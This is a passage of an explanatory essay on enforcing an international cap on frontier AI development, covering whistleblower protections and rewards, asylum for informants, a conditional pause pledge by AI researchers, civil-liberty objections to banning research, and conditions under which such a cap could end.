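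Scher and colleagues point out that Recital 172 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report infringements of the act. Legislators set these protections to apply from August 2026. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a serious danger from AI even if their employer has broken no law. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

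A cap would make some of these differences less important. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, so ordinary whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported one at a private company. Those protections would be much weaker in a government's secret project, where disclosure could be a crime. EU whistleblower law leaves national security to the member states.

The draft agreement also tries to protect people who report violations. It would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped someone from reporting, and it would treat retaliation as a violation itself. The protections would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and family members. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains nothing similar, so a nuclear scientist who informs on a government has only whatever protection that government's laws provide.

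Money could make reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. If a regulator used the same rule and fined an AI company $500 million for a forbidden run, the informant would receive between $50 million and $150 million, enough to matter even to a well-paid researcher. The Commission pays only after a successful case, so people who invent claims, as Curveball did, have little to gain.

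A government running a secret project would not pay a fine, so there would be no fine to share with a whistleblower. The other members of the agreement would have to offer a fixed reward, and Scher and colleagues worry that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. China or the United States might refuse to sign an agreement that offered rewards for its officials' secrets.

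For staff in such a project, safety would also matter more than money. Suppose that staying quiet is worth 10. An informant who escapes gets a reward of 20, but one who gets caught suffers a loss of 50. If q is the chance of escaping, reporting pays when

20q − 50(1 − q) > 10,

which means that q must be above 0.86. Doubling the reward to 40 lowers this only to 0.67, so even then an informant would need a two in three chance of escaping. Anonymous channels and help with leaving the country would raise q directly.

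The draft therefore requires members to offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers and their families, and to provide travel documents and a safe route. One precedent is an American law of 1949 that allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. Ordinary refugee law may not be enough, because it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a government could say it was only prosecuting a spy. Scher and colleagues think the rules may need changing to cover AI informants explicitly.

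An offer of asylum helps only people who can get out of their country. The CIA was able to bring Chang Hsien-yi and his family out of Taiwan, but most of the Soviet scientists who knew about the biological weapons programme could not travel abroad. A government planning a secret AI project would presumably confiscate its staff's passports. Asylum would therefore help most at the start, when people had been invited to join but could still leave.

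### Promises among researchers

A researcher who wants AI development to slow down has little reason to quit alone, because the employer can hire a replacement and competitors will carry on. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to address this. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier company made the same promise. During that time, they could take a holiday, go on unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research.

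A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. The signatories' names would stay secret until the condition was met, so nobody would risk their job for a gesture that changed nothing. The running totals would show how much support there was. The proposal suggests surveying staff first to find out what values of N and K they would accept.

The companies on its provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the pledge needs N signatures from every company, too few at DeepSeek would stop it from taking effect even if a thousand people signed at OpenAI. Chinese researchers who signed could face punishment from the state as well as dismissal. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet but would also revive the fear that a pause only helps China.

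The organisers would have to confirm, without alerting employers, that signatories worked at these companies, and according to the proposal, every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. Foreign staff could lose their visas along with their jobs. A walkout would also achieve less once AI systems did most of the research.

Scientists have voluntarily restricted their own research before. In 1975, after a voluntary pause, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to forbid certain dangerous experiments in genetic engineering. In January 2012, bird flu researchers stopped work on making the virus more transmissible. They expected to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. These restrictions were short or narrow, and most of the people involved worked in universities, where they had less to lose by stopping than AI staff with shares would. The Asilomar rules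 also did not affect the secret Soviet laboratories that were taking up genetic engineering at the time.

A pledge would be more useful for winning a cap than for enforcing one. If several hundred researchers at each company promised to give up months of pay, politicians would have better evidence of staff opinion than any open letter has provided. But the pledge would not bind people who intended to join a secret project, because they would not sign it.

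### The objection to policing research

Banning research is much more intrusive than counting chips. The draft would let officials decide which ideas scientists may pursue, teach and publish. American and Chinese interviewers could question researchers about their work, and officials would track where former AI specialists worked. Governments could use these powers against critics, and cautious scientists might avoid lawful subjects close to the banned research.

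The ban would also face a legal challenge in the United States. The government long treated encryption software as a weapon that needed an export licence. When the doctoral student Daniel Bernstein challenged this rule, a federal court in California ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment. American law does treat nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even outside government, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but officials dropped the case.

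Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that allowing it to continue would lead to more intrusive measures. As algorithms improved, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers to enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues consider this monitoring morally undesirable, even if it were possible. A narrow research ban would affect thousands of specialists but spare everyone else.

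They also argue that uncontrolled AI development is the greater threat to freedom. They write that, on the present course, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They propose to limit abuse by defining the ban narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent.

The first reply is strong if a strict cap is necessary. The second persuades only people who believe that superintelligence is close and that a few people could control it. Someone who doubts this would give up real freedoms to prevent an unlikely tyranny. The proposed safeguards would also work better in countries with independent courts. In China, the state would police its own use of the new powers, and a foreign inspector who cared mainly about AI might not object to a dissident's arrest.

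Compliance also depends on whether researchers see the ban as legitimate. Many Germans in the 1920s thought the Treaty of Versailles was unjust, so they regarded people who exposed illegal rearmament as traitors. If AI researchers came to see a research ban as censorship, fewer would report a colleague who broke it. Governments that want informants therefore have a practical reason to keep the ban narrow. Scher considers whistleblower programmes among the least invasive ways to enforce the ban, with little risk of abuse.

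### Conditions for ending a cap

A researcher might accept a five-year pause but fight a permanent ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement could state when its limits would loosen or end. Finke reviewed arms and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the agreement to lapse altogether. Most specify only how long they last or how a country may leave.

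An ideal condition for lifting the cap would be met only when AI had become safe to develop, and everyone could tell when that had happened. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but unrelated to safety. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide, but governments could argue for years about whether there had been enough. Scher and colleagues would look for a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A company with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to persuade the experts that it was safe to lift the cap.

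Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

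Conditions for lifting the cap that are based on safety research would give AI staff a reason to cooperate. Their permitted work would bring the end of the cap closer, and a conviction for forbidden research could exclude them from frontier projects when those resumed. In the model, the first effect raises S and the second raises L. No one has tested whether researchers would respond this way. Researchers who expect the conditions never to be met would treat the cap as permanent.

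A fixed expiry date has dangers of its own. Companies that expected the cap to expire could spend its last years preparing to race ahead, as Finke acknowledges. Opponents would also know when to apply pressure. The Japanese naval staff began fighting renewal of the London Treaty more than six years before it was due to expire. Opponents of the cap would have an easier task under Finke's plan, because a government that wanted the cap to end would only have to refuse an extension.

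The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes withdrawal much slower, because a country that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. The other countries may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence. If researchers persuaded their government to withdraw so that they could resume frontier work, it would no longer have the computers they needed.
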